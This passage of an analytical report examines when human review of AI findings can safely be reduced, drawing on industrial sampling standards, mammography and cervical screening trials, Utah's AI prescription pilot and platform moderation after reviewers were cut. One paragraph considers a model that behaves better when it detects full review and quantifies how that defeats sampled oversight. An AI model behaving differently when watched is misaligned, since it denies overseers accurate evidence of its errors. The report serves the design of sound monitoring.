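| Normal to reduced | A score for good results reaches 30 |
| Reduced to normal | 1 lot fails |

FAO's *Information Document on Practical Examples of Sampling Plans*, written for food inspectors, replaces the score of 30 with a simpler rule of ten lots without a rejection. It also counts only a lot's first inspection, so a supplier can't improve its record by resubmitting failed lots.

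The rules make it much easier to lose reduced inspection than to earn it. They also make tightening compulsory but let whoever is responsible for quality decide whether to allow reduced inspection. An overloaded review team tends to do the opposite, reading less as soon as the queue grows and reading more again only if somebody argues for it.

*Skip-lot sampling* goes further, because inspectors accept some lots without opening them. *Third Revision of ISO 2859-1* (Vandenbemden, 2026) explains that the new edition adds it as a further step in the switching rules. A separate standard, ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2005), requires at least ten lots in a row to pass and a second score to reach 50 within 20 lots. If a lot passes only when its sample has no defects, each pass adds 3 points, so qualifying takes 17 lots. If the limit is one defect, a clean sample adds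 5 points and a sample with one defect adds only 1. A failure resets the score to zero. Once lots qualify, inspectors open between one in two and one in five, chosen at random.

Skip-lot sampling also requires the product to have a stable design and, unless the parties agree otherwise, six months of acceptable quality. It cannot be used for products that can have critical defects. The supplier must have its own quality system, which ISO assumes includes inspecting every lot, so the buyer skips only a second inspection. A direct report has no equivalent first inspection unless the finder's own check counts, and that check may miss the same kinds of errors as the finder.

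Checking fewer batches makes a decline in accuracy slower to detect. Suppose reviewers check 80 findings from each weekly batch and accept the batch if no more than two are false. If the error rate jumps from 1% to 5%, each batch they check has a 77% chance of failing. Reviewers who check every batch will see a failure after 1.3 weeks on average, while those who check one batch in five will take 6.5 weeks.

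### Where findings differ from factory parts

Dodge's 1.1% limit depends on the process being in *statistical control*. *Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines this as every item having the same chance of being defective, independently of the others. Lieberman (1953), in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan*, proved that a limit still exists without statistical control, but a different one.

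In the worst case, every item is good during full inspection and every item is bad during sampling. With *i* = 100 and *f* = 0.1, each cycle consists of 100 good items followed by an average of ten bad ones, and the inspector catches only the last. On average, nine of every 110 items, or 8.2%, are defects that get through. A machine is unlikely to fail in this pattern, but a model would come closer to it if it behaved better when it could tell that people were reading everything.

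Ordinary model errors tend to come in clusters. One mistake about how a project handles permissions may lead a model to produce 20 false reports in a row. Dodge's plan can stop such a cluster partway, but only if each finding waits for the verdict on the one before. In that case, if reviewers are sampling one finding in ten, about 8 of the 20 will get through before they catch one, and the return to full review will stop the rest. If verdicts take a day and findings go out within minutes, nearly all 20 will get through. Clusters also make a clean run weaker evidence, since 100 real findings from one project show little about the next.

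Reviewers' own mistakes do more damage. Suppose they miss 30% of false findings, as people missed rare targets in baggage scans. In the example with a 2% error rate, the finder will appear to have an error rate of 1.4%, so the plan will require less review. Reviewers will read 31% of findings instead of 46%, and the share of findings that are false and get through will rise from 1.1% to 1.6%. The guaranteed limit will also no longer hold. If 20% of findings are false, the plan will keep reviewers on full review almost permanently, yet 6 of every 100 findings will still be false and get through. The 2026 edition of ISO 2859-1 has a new clause on inspection errors, but an organisation needs planted errors or second reviews to measure how often its own reviewers make mistakes.

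Factory rules also assume that the production process stays the same. ISO intends inspectors to apply its rules separately to each producer and each process. A new model version is in effect a new production process, and so is the same model with new instructions or tools. If a developer replaces its model every few months, no version will last through the six months of good quality that skip-lot sampling normally requires.

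A finder's precision can fall even when the finder stays the same, because what it scans changes. Unlike a factory that makes the same part all year, a finder moves from one project to another. It may also scan the same project repeatedly while maintainers fix flaws, which lowers the base rate of flaws and therefore the finder's precision.

These rules control errors in what a finder reports, but not what it misses. If a model checks the findings and discards some, the organisation needs a separate sample of the discarded findings (an elusion sample), with its own trigger for restoring review.

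### Conditions for model findings

An organisation can still adapt the factory rules, starting by qualifying each class of finding separately. Suppose 60 of 1,000 findings are false, for a precision of 94%. The findings might include 950 reports of memory errors, of which 19 are false, and 50 reports of missing permission checks, of which 41 are false. With the costs used earlier, skipping review would be worthwhile for the memory errors, where precision is 98%, but not for the permission reports, where it is only 18%, unless delay was expensive. A single policy of skipping review for all the findings would send out all 41 false permission reports.

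A team too far behind to review every finding can also work class by class. It can fully review one class, relax review there if the results are good enough, and use the hours it saves on the next class. Utah's staged scheme for prescriptions also relaxes human review in steps. Some classes should never qualify for relaxed review. By analogy with the ban on skip-lot sampling for products with critical defects, these would be classes where one false finding could do grave harm before anyone corrected it.

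Every class of findings should have to qualify again after a change to the model, its instructions, its tools or the type of material it searches. Similarly, *MIL-STD-1916*, a US military standard, requires full inspection to resume when units no longer have the same configuration, when production conditions become unstable, or after a stoppage of more than three operating days. With *i* = 100, requalifying takes about 130 findings on average if 0.5% are false and 327 if 2% are. At four hours per review, that is about 520 or 1,300 hours per class. If an organisation adopts every new version, requalification could take up much of the reviewer time it had saved.

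A good record with the previous version might justify a shorter test. ISO lets the responsible authority consider a supplier's qualification for a similar product when deciding how much more assessment is necessary, but it still expects an assessment of the new product. The organisation has to know when the model changes in order to requalify it, so it should use a fixed version instead of one that the developer can update without notice.

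Some random checking has to continue for as long as the finder is in use. Otherwise, nobody would notice if the finder got worse, and no trigger could restore review. Whatever the error rate, checking one finding in ten lets through about nine false findings for each one it catches, and checking one in a hundred lets through about 99. The organisation should set the minimum checking rate by deciding how many false findings it can tolerate sending before it catches one.

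The trigger for restoring review should be written down before review is relaxed, and should take effect without a further decision. Dodge's trigger, a single defect, suits findings where errors should almost never occur. If a 5% error rate is tolerable for a class of findings, a rule based on failed batches makes more sense, because isolated errors are normal. Recipients' rejections should also count towards the trigger, since recipients have already checked those findings, but a lack of response should not count as acceptance.

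Organisations also need a rule for a finder that keeps failing. Plans like Dodge's respond only by keeping inspectors on full inspection, and Hryniewicz's *Acceptance sampling of discrete continuous processes* proposes adding alarms for deterioration to them. ISO's rule that sampling stops after five failed lots serves the same purpose. For model findings, a similar rule would mean sending nothing more from the failing class until somebody had found and fixed the cause.

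Some errors also require rechecking earlier work. In a *MIL-STD-1916* example, inspectors look for a missing spot weld on metal parts. After 116 good parts in a row, they check only one in 48. If the welding machine stopped working, an average of 47 unwelded parts would pass before they caught one. For a critical defect, the standard therefore requires inspectors to recheck everything made since the last good unit they found. Likewise, a team that discovers a dangerously wrong finding should recheck what it has sent since its last clean check. It also has to warn recipients, who may already have acted on some of those findings.

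These rules work only if people are available to do the extra checking. *MIL-STD-1916* permits continuous sampling only where there is enough staff, space and equipment at or near the inspection station to resume full inspection when necessary. Many organisations will find this the hardest condition to meet, because they relaxed review for lack of reviewers. With 1,000 findings a week at half an hour each, a one-in-ten sample takes 50 hours and full review takes 500. An organisation that cuts its team to 50 hours a week can detect a decline in the quality of findings but can't return to full review.

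A review team can also slow the AI finder, whereas slowing production in a factory is costly. With 200 reviewer hours a week, the team could restore full review by limiting the finder to 400 findings a week. Real findings would then wait or go undiscovered, at a loss of *D* each. That is often acceptable for minor bugs, but less so for flaws that attackers are likely to find.

Recipients also need to know how thoroughly the findings they receive have been checked. ISO recommends that the parties record their choices about skip-lot inspection in writing, and the buyer can make the standard part of its contract. Open-source maintainers usually have no contract with the people who send them vulnerability reports, so they need public notice instead. Anthropic made this kind of commitment when it promised to announce changes to its process in advance. A useful notice would state the classes of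 finding and model version it covers, the share of findings that people still check, the latest error rate, and the trigger for restoring review. Each unreviewed finding should also carry a label saying so, because the maintainer who opens it may not have seen the notice.

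## Medicine: trials and staged reductions of human reading

Factory rules for when to cut review depend on inspectors being able to recognise a defect. In medicine, a missed disease often becomes apparent only later, outside the review. For example, a woman may find a lump a year after two doctors passed her scan as normal. Swedish researchers used such later diagnoses to judge reduced human reading in a randomised trial, which makes breast screening the best-tested case of relaxed review.

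### Two readers for every mammogram

In most organised European breast screening programmes, two radiologists read each mammogram. If they disagree, or both see something suspicious, a consensus meeting or an arbitrator usually decides what happens next, as *How much radiologist time can be saved by implementing AI* explains. European guidelines recommend double reading, but according to *Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, several countries have too few breast radiologists to sustain it easily.

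Most of this effort goes into confirming that women don't have cancer, since a round of screening finds it in fewer than one woman in a hundred. Double reading also misses many cancers. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* cites German data from 2011 to 2016 in which screening caught only 70% to 72% of them. Reduced reading has to match that standard rather than catch every cancer.

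### How the Swedish trial cut the reading

The MASAI trial randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to reading with AI support. In the AI group, software scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. About 90% of scans had a single reader, according to *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening*.

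The radiologists could see the software's assessment as they read, so the trial tested the whole arrangement, including any harm caused when radiologists followed a wrong AI rating.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an interim safety analysis of the first 80,033 women, in which radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.1 without it. The difference could have been due to chance (P = 0.052), but it was reasonable evidence that detection had not fallen.

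In 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues published the screening results for all the women. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the later cancers in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
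| Women recalled for tests | 1,110 (2.1%) | 1,027 (1.9%) |
| Recalled without cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group did 44% fewer readings and found 29% more cancers, with nearly the same number of false alarms. They probably saved less than 44% of their working time, because consensus meetings and follow-up tests also take time and their group had slightly more recalls.

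### Cancers that appeared between screenings

An *interval cancer* is one that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnose before the next round. Gommers and colleagues also included cancers diagnosed within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. The trial's main outcome was the rate of interval cancers.

Later biopsy results are much stronger evidence of accuracy than agreement between the AI and radiologists, which can't reveal a tumour that both overlooked. Such a tumour keeps growing, and the biopsy that later confirms it doesn't depend on what anyone thought of the original scan.

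The interval rate also has an advantage over the number of cancers found, because a system cannot lower it by finding harmless cancers. Some cancers grow so slowly that they would never have made the woman ill, and finding more of them adds treatment without preventing harm. Finding them also raises *sensitivity*, here the share of all known cancers that screening caught. Sensitivity was 80.5% with AI support and 73.8% without it, but a system that found many harmless cancers could achieve the same improvement.

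In the trial, screening with AI support found 76 more cancers, but there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. On those figures, most of the extra cancers would not otherwise have been diagnosed within two years. Some would presumably have appeared at the next screening or later, when they might have been harder to treat, and others might never have caused symptoms. Of the 76 extra cancers, 53 were invasive and 23 were *in situ*, meaning they had not spread into surrounding tissue.

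*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert position paper, interprets the increase as a real benefit because most of the additional cancers were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is plausible, but the next screening round would be a better test. If AI support had mainly found dangerous cancers early, fewer should turn up in the AI-supported group in that round.

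The trial met its aim of showing that AI support did not increase interval cancers by more than 20%, but it did not show a reduction. ecancer reports that AI support reduced cancer diagnoses in the following years by 12%, but the 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two groups runs from 0.65 to 1.18. The data are therefore compatible with anything from about a third fewer interval cancers to 18% more.

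At the unfavourable end of that range, reduced reading would cause about one additional interval cancer per 3,000 women screened, which even a trial with more than 100,000 participants could not rule out. More aggressive interval cancers were also rarer with AI support (43, against 59), but the numbers are small enough that chance could explain the difference.

The MASAI result applies to one country's screening programme and one AI product, with fairly experienced radiologists. The ASCO Post quotes the investigators as saying that health services may consider using this kind of screening, which is reasonable if a radiologist still reads every scan. The trial supports replacing the second reader for most women, but it did not test clearing any scans without a radiologist reading them.

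### Routine use in Germany and Denmark

Trials recruit particular clinics and follow a protocol, so evidence from ordinary practice is useful too. In Germany's PRAIM study, described in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, 119 radiologists at 12 sites screened about 463,000 women. For each scan, they could choose whether to use a viewer with AI support. The software labelled clearly unsuspicious scans as normal. If a radiologist judged a scan normal but the software had classified it as highly suspicious, an alert prompted the radiologist to look again.

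In PRAIM, radiologists with AI support found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without it. They also recalled slightly fewer women, 37.4 per 1,000 compared with 38.3. Two people still read each scan, so the results are evidence that AI can improve double reading, but they don't show that one reader is enough.

The software's alerts led to 204 cancer diagnoses that the radiologist might otherwise have missed. Radiologists also pursued some of the scans that the software labelled normal and found 20 cancers. That is a small number for well over 100,000 scans, but a programme that stopped reading "normal" scans would have missed all 20 at that screening and could not have learned about them until the women fell ill or came back.

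The Capital Region of Denmark did reduce the number of readers. Its software picked out scans that were probably normal, which one radiologist then read, while two read the others with AI support. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* gives the results before and after the change:

| | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 7.0 | 8.2 |
| False alarms | 2.39% | 1.63% |
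| Share of recalled women who had cancer | 22.6% | 33.6% |
| Share of cancers no larger than 1 cm | 36.6% | 44.9% |

Reading work fell by 33.5% and recalls by about 20%. The result for false alarms is better than MASAI's, but it comes from comparing different women screened at different times. The screening took place during and after the Covid-19 pandemic, which may have changed who came for screening and how long they had waited. Staff, equipment and recall habits can also change over two years.

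PRAIM's comparison has a different weakness because radiologists chose when to use the AI viewer. They may have used it on easier scans or on days when they had more time. PRAIM adjusted for recorded differences but could not adjust for unrecorded ones, such as a radiologist's hunch about a scan. In MASAI, random assignment made such differences unlikely to favour either group.

Another design avoids the problem by having every reader assess the same scans, so that both arrangements are compared on the same women. In the Swedish ScreenTrustCAD study, one radiologist plus AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, with 4% fewer recalls, according to *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*. But each radiologist knew that a colleague would also read the scan, and might have read it differently as the only human reader.

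All four studies found more cancers with AI, and in three of them the gain was about one per 1,000 women or slightly more. This consistency makes confounding unlikely to explain the whole increase. It is weaker evidence about harm, because only interval cancers can show whether reduced reading misses more of the cancers that matter. According to the same paper, which reports a 2026 study of several ways to fit AI into screening, the gains depend on the tool and on how clinics use it. A region that adopts a different product can't assume it will get MASAI's results.

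### Cervical smears and the limits of a reader's day

American laboratories faced a similar problem with cervical smears decades earlier. A screener looks through a microscope for a few abnormal cells among many thousands of normal ones, and most slides contain no abnormal cells. In 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that some laboratories paid screeners by the slide and let them read far too many. Congress passed a law on laboratory standards the next year.

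The federal rules that followed let one person read at most 100 slides in 24 hours, spread over at least eight hours. This maximum is not a target, and a supervisor must set a limit for each screener based on that person's performance and reconsider it at least every six months.

Laboratories must also re-examine at least 10% of the cases that screeners called negative before they report the results. These must include some cases chosen at random and some from women at higher risk. The random cases are in effect an elusion sample required by law.

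Even if the random part of the sample covered a tenth of the negative slides, it would leave about nine errors uncorrected for each one it caught, so it is more useful for estimating the error rate than for correcting errors. Filling the rest of the sample with slides from high-risk women should catch more errors per slide.

The rules also require a check based on later outcomes. When a woman's smear shows cancer or a serious precancerous change, the laboratory must re-examine any negative slides it still has from her previous five years. The second reader knows the outcome, and so may see abnormalities that a careful screener could reasonably have missed. Still, the review gives the laboratory information about its misses that agreement between screeners cannot provide.

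In 2003, US regulators approved a system that scans each slide and directs the screener to 22 areas. If those look normal, the screener can pass the slide without examining the rest. Assisted reading was much quicker than manual reading, and the study behind the approval found it at least as sensitive for most abnormalities.

The time saved gave laboratories a reason to raise screeners' workloads. Regulators later clarified that a slide counts as half a slide toward the daily limit if the screener looks only at the selected areas, which allows up to 200 a day. A slide that also needs a full examination counts as one and a half. But Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues found in 2010 that screeners' accuracy dropped significantly when they examined more than 100 slides a day with the system. A professional task force later recommended that laboratories average no more than 70 a day.

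A British trial was less favourable, even without an increase in workload. *Automation-assisted versus manual reading of cervical cytology* (Kitchener and colleagues, 2011) compared the two methods on samples from about 73,000 women. Assisted reading was considerably faster but 8% less sensitive for moderate or worse precancerous changes. The missed cases would have been hard to notice in routine laboratory work, because a slide with a missed abnormality looks like any other negative one.

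An accuracy figure for a person working with a machine therefore applies to the workload at which it was measured. A hospital that introduces AI-supported mammography and then gives each radiologist twice as many scans is using an arrangement that MASAI did not test.

### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is also relaxing human review of prescription renewals. Under an agreement with the state, the company Doctronic uses AI to decide whether patients can renew prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. The patient proves their identity and photographs the label or bottle. The software checks the prescription against a national database, asks about side effects, other medicines and recent changes in health, and then approves the renewal or refers the case to a doctor. It is not allowed to start a new drug, change a treatment or handle controlled substances.

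The finding here is that a renewal is appropriate, and sending it to a pharmacy without a doctor's approval is a direct report. The agreement, which the parties signed in October 2025, appears as Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026). It relaxes review in three phases:

| Phase | Cases | What doctors review |
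|---|---|---|
| One | First 250 patients | Every decision, before the pharmacy receives it |
| Two | Next 1,000 patients | Every decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5% to 10% of renewals each month |

Other accounts describe a stricter first phase. *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each class of medication. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, a summary by the law firm Dinsmore, also gives 250 per class, followed by random checks of about 10%. The agreement's drug list has at least nine classes, such as cardiovascular and mental health drugs, so a per-class threshold would require at least 2,250 reviews before the AI could act alone in all of them.

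The second phase is unclear as well. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that the company will check 10% of cases in that phase, but the agreement requires review of every case. Readers can't tell from these accounts how much checking AI renewals receive.

Before the pilot, Doctronic supported its proposal with a study of 500 urgent-care consultations, in which its AI's treatment plan matched the doctor's 99.2% of the time. Both company founders were among the study's authors. The study tested treatment of new complaints, which is a different task from deciding whether someone should stay on a blood-pressure drug.

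The pilot's own early results were less favorable. In the first five months, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases, and the reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of those recommendations. In the other 9%, the doctor wanted more information, and a second doctor reviewed the case. Fierce Healthcare reports that at least one doctor found the renewal appropriate in 97% of cases.

The 97% figure is biased in the AI's favor. A second doctor could overturn the first doctor's objection to a recommendation, but no second doctor looked for mistakes among the 91% that the first had approved. Doctors also judged each renewal on the information the AI had gathered. If a patient forgot to mention a drug and the AI failed to ask about it, the reviewer would probably miss the danger too.

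Doctors agreed with 69% of the AI's decisions to refer a case and called the other 31% too cautious. One founder said the company could tune the system to approve more cases. That may well help patients, but the tuned system would in effect be a new version and should have to qualify again.

### Whether 250 cases are enough

A review of 250 cases can detect common problems. If 2% of approvals were unsafe and doctors recognised every unsafe one, they would almost certainly see at least one in 250. But by the rule of three, 250 approvals with no errors would be compatible with an error rate as high as 1.2%, or 1,200 in every 100,000 renewals.

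Suppose instead that one renewal in 10,000 does serious harm.

| Approvals reviewed | Chance of seeing at least one such case |
|---|---|
| 250 | 2.5% |
| 1,250 | 12% |
| 2,250 | 20% |
| 30,000 | 95% |

The first two phases together would therefore miss the problem about seven times out of eight. In the third phase, if the AI renewed 100,000 prescriptions a year, about ten would do serious harm. A doctor reviewing a 10% sample would see one of them on average, and only after the patient had received the medicine.

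An overall threshold of 250 patients also tests individual drugs very little, since it averages just over one patient for each of the 190 drugs. The list includes vitamin supplements and hay fever tablets, but also the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban and the heart-rhythm drug flecainide, where a mistake can be much more dangerous. A separate threshold for each class would help, although a class can still include drugs with very different risks. Continuing to review every renewal of the few riskiest drugs would be more useful.

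Doctronic's agreement requires the company to measure how often doctors agree with the AI, among other things, but doesn't set a pass mark. Utah's second pilot, with the company Legion, sets one: doctors must agree with the AI on more than 98% of the first 250 requests and more than 99% of the next 1,000, according to the Utah Department of Commerce. Doctronic's 91% would have failed by that standard, and so would the more generous 97%, though Legion handles only psychiatric drugs.

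Even with these pass marks, an AI that doctors disagreed with 2% of the time would pass Legion's first stage by luck in about 44% of attempts, though it would almost always fail the second. The larger problem is that the pass marks measure agreement with doctors rather than harm to patients.

### Objections, and what has happened since

On 20 April 2026 the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked the state to suspend the programme immediately. Its members wrote that they had learned of it only after it was live. They also wrote that every refill requires clinical judgment, because a patient who keeps renewing without it may stay on an outdated treatment for months or years.

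State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Division of Professional Licensing's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026), they replied that medical professionals had vetted the plan and that a doctor was still approving every renewal. This answers the charge of immediate danger well, but it doesn't address the board's concern about later phases, when renewals will no longer need a doctor's approval beforehand.

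National doctors' groups objected too. The head of the American Medical Association told Fortune (2026) that medicine also depends on judgment, context and accountability. The American College of Physicians said that agreement rates alone do not show that the tool is safe for independent use.

Supporters can reply that existing renewals often aren't reviewed carefully. Doctronic's proposal says clinicians often renew prescriptions without contact with the patient, and a patient who can't reach a doctor may run out of medicine. If so, the AI's questions could be an improvement. But the pilot has no comparison group, so its results can't show whether patients do better or worse than they would with their usual doctor.

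The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents about three months into the pilot. Doctronic had rated its disagreements with doctors as carrying no more than minor-to-moderate risk. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found potential weaknesses, and the office acknowledged that it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits. The lack of reported incidents is weak evidence of safety at this stage, because doctors were approving every request and the company has to report only the harms it becomes aware of.

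The state has since tightened the pilot. *Healthcare AI*, a State of Utah presentation to the licensing board, lists an independent evaluation, better use of patients' health records and the removal of one drug. Records can reveal a drug or diagnosis that the patient left out, which should help with the weakness in the doctors' review. According to the presentation, reviewers also agree with the AI as often as with each other. This is weak support for letting the AI act alone, for the same reasons as in other agreement studies.

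Seven months after the launch, Doctronic was still in phase one. The agreement runs for only 12 months, with one possible extension, which left little time to learn about the later phases. Utah has meanwhile widened the experiment. Bruce (2026), in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands*, reported in October that Nolla and August AI had joined Doctronic and Legion, and the health systems Intermountain and University of Utah Health had signed on.

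### What it would take to test relaxed review elsewhere

MASAI measured an outcome that did not depend on the readers, and it had a randomly chosen control group. Utah has neither so far, but its regulator can end the pilot at any time and for any reason. Utah could add both by randomly assigning willing patients to AI renewal or their usual doctor, then comparing hospital admissions and gaps in treatment. Detecting a rise in serious harm from one patient in 1,000 to two in 1,000 would take about 23,500 patients in each group.

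Organisations that report software flaws could run a smaller version of such a trial. With maintainers' consent, Anthropic could randomly choose which findings to send directly and which to review first, then compare how many flaws maintainers fixed, how long the fixes took and how many hours they lost to false reports. Measuring common outcomes like these takes far fewer cases than measuring rare harms.

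Missed flaws would be harder to count than missed cancers. A missed cancer usually brings the patient back to a doctor, and a cancer registry can link the diagnosis to the earlier scan. A real flaw that a checker discarded may stay unnoticed for years, and if an attacker uses it, people may not connect the attack with the discarded finding. An organisation can make that connection possible by keeping discarded findings and searching them whenever someone else reports a flaw in the same code, much as American laboratories go back to a woman's old slides.

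## Content moderation: what happened when platforms cut human review

In March 2020 the pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to send many of their content reviewers home. The episode is a natural experiment because neither company had decided that its models were ready to work alone. The companies' transparency reports recorded some of what followed. In content moderation, a finding is a model's judgment that a post breaks the platform's rules. Removing the post without human review resembles a direct report, except that the author loses the post at once and has to ask for it back.

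### YouTube in 2020

Normally, YouTube's models flag videos and people decide whether to remove them. Every quarter, reviewers decide that millions of flagged videos can stay up, according to YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020). When it had far fewer reviewers, the company let its systems remove videos unchecked, knowing that some harmless ones would be removed too. Limiting removals to what people had time to check would have left more harmful videos up.

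Tubefilter (2020) reported the figures for the end of 2019. The figures for the next two quarters are in Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter* and TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators*.

| | Oct–Dec 2019 | Jan–Mar 2020 | Apr–Jun 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 5.9 million | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Share of removals appealed | 1.9% | 2.7% | 2.9% |
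| Share of appeals that succeeded | 22% | 25% | 50% |
| Videos reinstated | about 25,000 | 41,000 | 161,000 |

In June 2020, Google changed how it counts appeals, according to its *YouTube Community Guidelines enforcement visible changes*, so the 2019 column is not strictly comparable with the others.

A reinstatement means that a person reviewed the video and judged its removal a mistake. Reinstatements roughly quadrupled from the first quarter of 2020 to the second. About half of that growth came from the larger number of removals, since creators appealed nearly the same share as before, and the other half came from a doubling of the success rate of appeals.

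The missing reviewers were only one cause. YouTube had also decided to remove more doubtful videos, especially in violent extremism and child safety, where it accepted lower accuracy and removals more than tripled. The pandemic may also have changed what people uploaded.

In September YouTube began bringing reviewers back. *Why YouTube Had To Replace AI With Humans For Pandemic Content Moderation* (Low, 2020) reproduces a Financial Times article in which Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, explained why. Mohan said the AI systems could spot potentially harmful videos but were often worse at deciding which ones to remove, especially in hate speech, harassment and medical misinformation. He also defended the systems' speed, saying that more than half of the removed videos had come down before anyone watched them.

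### The confidence threshold

A moderation model typically gives each post a score for how likely it is to break a rule. The platform can remove posts above one threshold automatically, leave up those below another, and send the rest to people. Suppose a model scores 100,000 posts, of which 3,000 break a rule:

| Score | Posts | Break a rule | Harmless |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 or higher | 1,000 | 980 | 20 |
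| 0.80 to 0.95 | 1,000 | 880 | 120 |
| 0.50 to 0.80 | 1,000 | 650 | 350 |
| Below 0.50 | 97,000 | 490 | 96,510 |

If people review the 2,000 posts in the two middle rows and make no mistakes, the platform wrongly removes only 20 posts and misses 490 violations. Without reviewers, it has to choose between the two kinds of error:

| | Wrongly removed | Violations missed |
|---|---|---|
| People review scores from 0.50 to 0.95 | 20 | 490 |
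| No review, removal at 0.95 | 20 | 2,020 |
| No review, removal at 0.80 | 140 | 1,140 |
| No review, removal at 0.50 | 490 | 490 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.95 to 0.80 catches 880 more violations but also removes 120 more harmless posts. Lowering it again to 0.50 catches only 650 more violations and removes another 350 harmless posts. A platform might accept that trade-off for material that endangers children but not for rude jokes. No threshold does as well as the reviewers did, but a better model could reduce both missed violations and wrongful removals by giving fewer posts intermediate scores.

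### Appeals as evidence

YouTube's 161,000 reinstatements were 1.4% of its removals in the second quarter of 2020. The share of wrongful removals could have been far higher, because creators appealed few of them. Assuming the reviewers decided every appeal correctly, the appeals show only that at least 1.4% of removals were wrong and at least another 1.4% were right.

Reading the 50% success rate as the error rate would be a mistake in the other direction. People who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal, so wrongful removals are probably overrepresented. Let *s* be the share of appeals that succeed, *w* the share of removals that are wrong, and *k* how many times likelier a wronged creator is to appeal than a rule-breaker. Then

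*s* / (1 − *s*) = *k* × *w* / (1 − *w*)

With *s* at 50%, the left side is 1. The share of removals that were wrong then depends on *k*, which nobody outside YouTube knows. The share is 50% if both groups are equally likely to appeal, 9% if wronged creators are ten times as likely to appeal, and 2% if they are fifty times as likely.

The equation is more useful for comparing two quarters. When the success rate rises from 25% to 50%, the left side triples, from 1/3 to 1. If *k* stays the same, the odds that a removal was wrong also triple, whatever the value of *k*.

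But *k* may have risen. YouTube stopped issuing strikes, the penalties that can eventually cost creators their channels, for most videos removed without human review. Rule-breakers then had less reason to appeal, and fewer appeals from them would raise the success rate even if removals were no less accurate. The timing is also imprecise. Google's *Transparency Report* says creators have 30 days to appeal, so some appeals in each quarter concern removals from the previous quarter.

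### Violations that stay up

When a platform wrongly leaves a post up, its author has no reason to appeal. Viewers can report it, but those who sought it out probably won't.

Facebook's experience in 2020 shows how little can be known about such misses. Rosen's *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (2020) describes how reviewers went home in March and the company relied more on its technology. Gizmodo's *Facebook Says Covid-19 Shutdowns Hurt Its Ability to Fight Suicide, Self-Injury* (2020) reports that Facebook acted on 5 million pieces of suicide and self-injury content in the last quarter of 2019, 1.7 million in the first quarter of 2020 and 911,000 in the second.

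Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers, but that explanation fits the second drop better than the first. Reviewers worked for at least two of the first three months of 2020, so losing them in March could not by itself have cut that quarter's total by two-thirds.

A fall in removals could also mean that people posted less of this material. Platforms can distinguish the two explanations by estimating *prevalence*, the share of views that go to violating content, but this also requires reviewers to label a sample. The Next Web (2020) reported that Facebook could not calculate the prevalence of violent and graphic content that quarter. According to Gizmodo, almost nobody could appeal either.

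Facebook had therefore lost much of its evidence about both kinds of error just as it changed how it made decisions. The digital rights group EFF objected, arguing that human moderators must supervise automated moderation and that users must be able to contest removals. A practical lesson for organisations short of reviewers is to reserve some of them to measure errors before assigning the rest to the queue.

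### Meta raises its threshold

In January 2025 Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, raised its thresholds for automated removals. Tech Policy Press' *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* quotes Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, as saying that filters would need "much higher confidence before taking down content". For less severe violations, Meta would rely more on users' reports. It also turned off automated systems that made too many mistakes, and it sometimes required several layers of review before a removal.

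Meta had estimated that one or two in every ten removals in December 2024 were mistakes. Its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reported that mistakes in the US had fallen by half, and its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) reported a reduction of more than 75%.

These figures are less impressive than they look, because a platform that removes less will make fewer mistakes even if its judgment doesn't improve. Social Media Today made this objection, and Engadget's *Facebook sees rise in violent content and harassment after policy changes* noted that Meta had not explained how it calculated the first reduction. If the share of removals that are wrong falls from 15% to 10% and the number of removals stays the same, mistakes fall by a third. For mistakes to fall by 75%, the platform must also make about 62% fewer removals.

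A higher threshold should let more violations through. In most categories Meta's prevalence estimates hardly moved, and bullying and harassment on Facebook rose only from 0.06–0.07% of views to 0.07–0.08% in the first quarter. Violent and graphic content is the exception:

| | Share of Facebook views | Meta's explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| Oct–Dec 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| Jan–Mar 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such content, and the effort to reduce mistakes |
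| Jul–Sep 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | Largely new reviewer training and workflows, which changed how people labeled samples |
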